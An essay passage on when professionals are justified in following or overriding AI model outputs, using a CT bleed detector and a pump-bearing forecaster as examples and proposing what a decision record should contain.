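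People can be justified in believing a model's result and still disagree about how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Physicians who accept the same prediction may differ on the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on a result.

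*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that the whole process has to be reliable, meaning a person who consults a particular model in a particular way. It cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people with AI support often did better than people alone. In prediction tasks, however, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A hospital therefore can't tell from a model's track record in tests how well its radiologists will do with it.

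### Reasons a professional can examine

Many ethicists hold that clinicians should not use a medical model unless someone can explain how it gets from inputs to outputs. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that such transparency is valuable because it lets a doctor assess the reasons for the model's output and revise her own judgement, but that greater accuracy or speed can sometimes outweigh it.

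In their main example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another. She sees that the patient's ethnicity influenced the recommendation, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind and knows more for the next patient. If the model were opaque but more accurate than doctors, keeping to her own plan would probably mean choosing the worse treatment. If she deferred, she would give up her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. She might also invent a reason for the model's answer and so deceive both herself and the patient.

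The dilemma is less severe when the person deciding can look for more evidence. A radiologist who disagrees with a model's flag can reopen the images or call a colleague, and may find a reason to change her mind that doesn't depend on how the model works. The dilemma remains for forecasts and treatment recommendations that nobody can check in time.

It is also uncertain how much the model's reasons would help. The experiments on explanations found that reasons often persuade people without helping them notice errors. Lim and colleagues discuss a hypothetical model that recommends palliative care partly because the patient likes badminton. They suggest this could prompt a useful conversation about how active he is. Even if it did, his doctor couldn't tell from that reason whether the recommendation was right.

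Lim and colleagues accept that critical engagement takes time that emergency doctors may not have. They cite a study of children whose hearts had stopped, in which each extra minute before an ambulance arrived reduced the odds of survival to discharge by 12%. For a stroke patient, too, examining the model's reasons at length could do more harm than good.

### A case unlike the test cases

Both positions run into difficulty when a case differs from those the developer or the hospital used to test the model. Suppose the hospital has tested the model on 980 of its own bleed-free scans, and a 38-year-old stroke patient arrives with a metal plate in his skull from an old operation. He belongs to several of the groups the hospital tested. The radiologist sees no bleed, but the model flags the scan.

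| Group | Bleed-free scans | Wrongly flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 980 | 49 | 5% |
| Under 40 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Metal in the skull | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Under 40 with metal in the skull | 3 | 1 | 33% |

A false alarm is very unlikely if the radiologist goes by the patient's age, but quite likely if she goes by the plate. The last group resembles him most, but it has only three scans, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

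In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that we can't assume a group's rate gives the right probability for each of its members, since everyone belongs to many groups. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and Hu discusses it in connection with the fairness of risk scores. More data helps only up to a point because, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains, nobody can measure the probability for one individual, only the average over a large enough group.

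*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) makes a similar argument against reliabilism. A model may be more reliable than doctors across the whole population but less reliable for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the other. Hatherley concludes that reliability can't yet settle most disagreements between a doctor and a model.

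In the example, the radiologist does have a reason to prefer one row. Metal causes bright streaks in CT images, and these can look like blood. She knows this from her training and couldn't have learned it from the error rates alone. A defender of reliabilism therefore needs the kind of reasons that Lim and colleagues value, at least to decide which part of the track record applies. The radiologist still can't be sure that the streaks triggered the flag.

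A transparent model might show that the streaks affected its output, but there could also be fresh blood beside the plate. An earlier scan with similar streaks would be better evidence.

The engineer may have no relevant group at all. Suppose her plant has fitted a pump with a variable-speed drive, and the vendor tested the model only on constant-speed pumps. The model predicts that the bearing will last another three months, but however good its average, it has no record on pumps like this one. If she could read the model's rules and saw that they assumed a constant speed, she would have a reason to distrust the forecast, but she still wouldn't know how long the bearing would last. The safest course is to decide as she would have without the model.

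To do that, someone has to notice that the case is unusual, and every patient is unusual in some way. Ferrario and colleagues mention "do-not-use" triggers, conditions under which staff should set an output aside. A hospital or plant could list the ones it knows about, such as metal in the skull or variable speed, but the list would leave out any weakness that nobody has discovered yet.

### What to write down

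A worker can justify her decision without explaining the model's output if she can show what she knew, what she checked and why she decided as she did. A useful record should let a colleague who wasn't there judge the decision and add to the evidence on how well people work with the model.

The record should begin with the worker's own finding and when she made it, since a finding made after she saw the model's output may not be independent. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a hospital can measure a model's accuracy from its outputs and the patients' outcomes, but needs more to find out whether people do better with the model than without it. The hospital has to know what the person thought, what the model answered, how the person consulted it, and what they finally decided.

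The model's version belongs in the record because an update can change the answer for the same inputs. Hatherley adds that if two hospitals update their copies separately, a doctor who works at both may get different answers to identical cases. He describes the *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose an update to the bleed detector raises correct outputs from 949 to 960 per 1,000, and 930 of the original 949 are still correct. The compatibility score is then 98%, and the new version is better overall but makes 19 errors that the old one didn't.

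The record should also include the error rates for this setting, and for the relevant group if anyone has measured them. The mock-juror experiments suggest that stating error rates may also help the worker in court. The record should then list the further evidence she sought, including any that turned out to be uninformative, and her reason for following or overriding the output. Finally, it should include a way to find out whether she was right, because otherwise it can't add to anyone's knowledge of the model's reliability.

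For the patient with the metal plate, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Own finding | 14:02, before seeing the model's result: no fresh blood, bright streaks beside metal plate |
| Model's output | 14:03, version 4.1: suspected bleed, no location given |
| Error rates here | 49 of 67 flags wrong in local test; 12 of 40 bleed-free scans flagged when skull contains metal |
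| Further evidence | 14:05, thin slices and last year's scan: straight streaks from the plate, similar last year |
| Decision and reason | 14:07, overrode: streaks account for every bright area. Can't exclude a very small bleed under the plate; told stroke physician |
| Follow-up | Compare with tomorrow's repeat scan |

Another radiologist could open last year's scan and see whether she agrees. The stroke physician learns that some doubt remains, which a report of only "no bleed" would have left out. The record doesn't show why the model flagged the scan, but neither doctor needs to know that to assess the decision.

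For the pump with the new drive, the engineer has received an alarm:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Own finding | Monday 08:10, after the alarm but before opening the diagnosis: worn bearing or effect of new drive |
| Model's output | 08:15, version 2.3: drive-end bearing, failure expected within two weeks |
| Error rates here | 4 of 20 replaced bearings were close to failure; no tests on variable-speed pumps |
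| Further evidence | 08:40, handheld meter: 5.4 mm per second, with a peak at 90 per second while the shaft turned 25 times per second. Oil sample sent, no result yet |
| Decision and reason | 09:00, followed in part: peak fits outer-ring damage, so replace at Saturday's planned stop. Two-week forecast unconfirmed, so measure daily and stop pump at 7.5 |
| Follow-up | Cut open old bearing and photograph the rings |

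The record shows that she has confirmed the bearing is damaged but not when it will fail. If the plant's staff counted this case simply as a correct alarm, they might later trust the model's predicted failure dates more than they should.

These records are invented, and nobody has tested whether this format improves decisions. Ferrario and colleagues recommend recording model versions and overrides as part of a reliable process, but their argument is philosophical, not based on a trial. Research on process accountability suggests that having to write down the evidence might make people look more carefully, unless they treat the record as just a form to fill in.

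### How a record can mislead

A worker can come up with her reasons after deciding. Suppose the radiologist dismisses a flag because most flags are false, and only later, when asked, writes that she recognised streaks from the metal. She may sincerely believe it. Lim and colleagues warn that even conscientious doctors who supply their own justifications for an opaque model's output can rationalise. Software can help by locking her first finding before it shows the output, and by dating any later addition. But a time stamp shows only when she typed a reason, not whether she acted on it.

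Letting a language model draft the justification makes this worse. Lim and colleagues compare such a program to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Because the rhetorician can argue well for anything, patients learn nothing from the arguments. If the program writes equally convincing text for right and wrong decisions, the text has a likelihood ratio of 1, in the sense used earlier for flags, and shouldn't change anyone's mind. A hospital could test this by asking the program to defend the opposite decision on the same scan.

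Drafted text may also weaken the worker's memory of the case. AHRQ notes that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it, and warns that clinicians who use AI to write their notes may recall less about their patients. A radiologist who approved a drafted reason might have little to add when a colleague questions her about it months later. It seems safer to let software fill in the times, version and error rates, and have her write or dictate the evidence and the reason.

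Template text causes a similar problem without any AI. "Images reviewed, flag considered, clinical judgement applied" would fit every scan. A good entry mentions something a colleague could look up and find to be false, such as similar streaks on last year's scan. A supervisor could check a few records a month by opening the scans and looking for what the entries describe.

Requiring records only for overrides gives clinicians a reason to agree with the model. If each record takes 30 seconds, a radiologist who rejects the 49 false flags in the thousand-scan example would spend about 25 minutes on records that accepting the flags would avoid. Such a log also leaves out the errors people make by following the model. In the melanoma experiment with 109 clinicians, 413 final diagnoses were wrong, and a log of overrides would omit the 195 in which the clinician agreed with the AI.

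Recording everything takes too much time, however. At 30 seconds a scan, a radiologist who reads 60 scans would need half an hour per shift for records. In the earlier example, half an hour was enough to check 15 scans carefully and prevent three missed bleeds a year. Ferrario and colleagues argue more generally that if better decisions require constant monitoring and long deliberation, the employer may only have shifted the burden onto the worker.

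A reasonable compromise would be to record the radiologist's every decision to follow or override a flag, plus her decisions on a random one in 20 of the unflagged scans. That makes about seven records a shift, which would take three and a half minutes. The random sample could reveal errors that she and the model share on unflagged scans, though slowly.

Prescribing software often asks doctors for a reason when they dismiss a drug warning. Hospitals could compare those reasons with the patients' charts to see how many are specific and true. To find out whether keeping records improves decisions, researchers would need to assign some radiologists to record nothing, some to record only overrides, and some to record every decision about a flag, then compare the errors each group caught, the time it took, and its workload.
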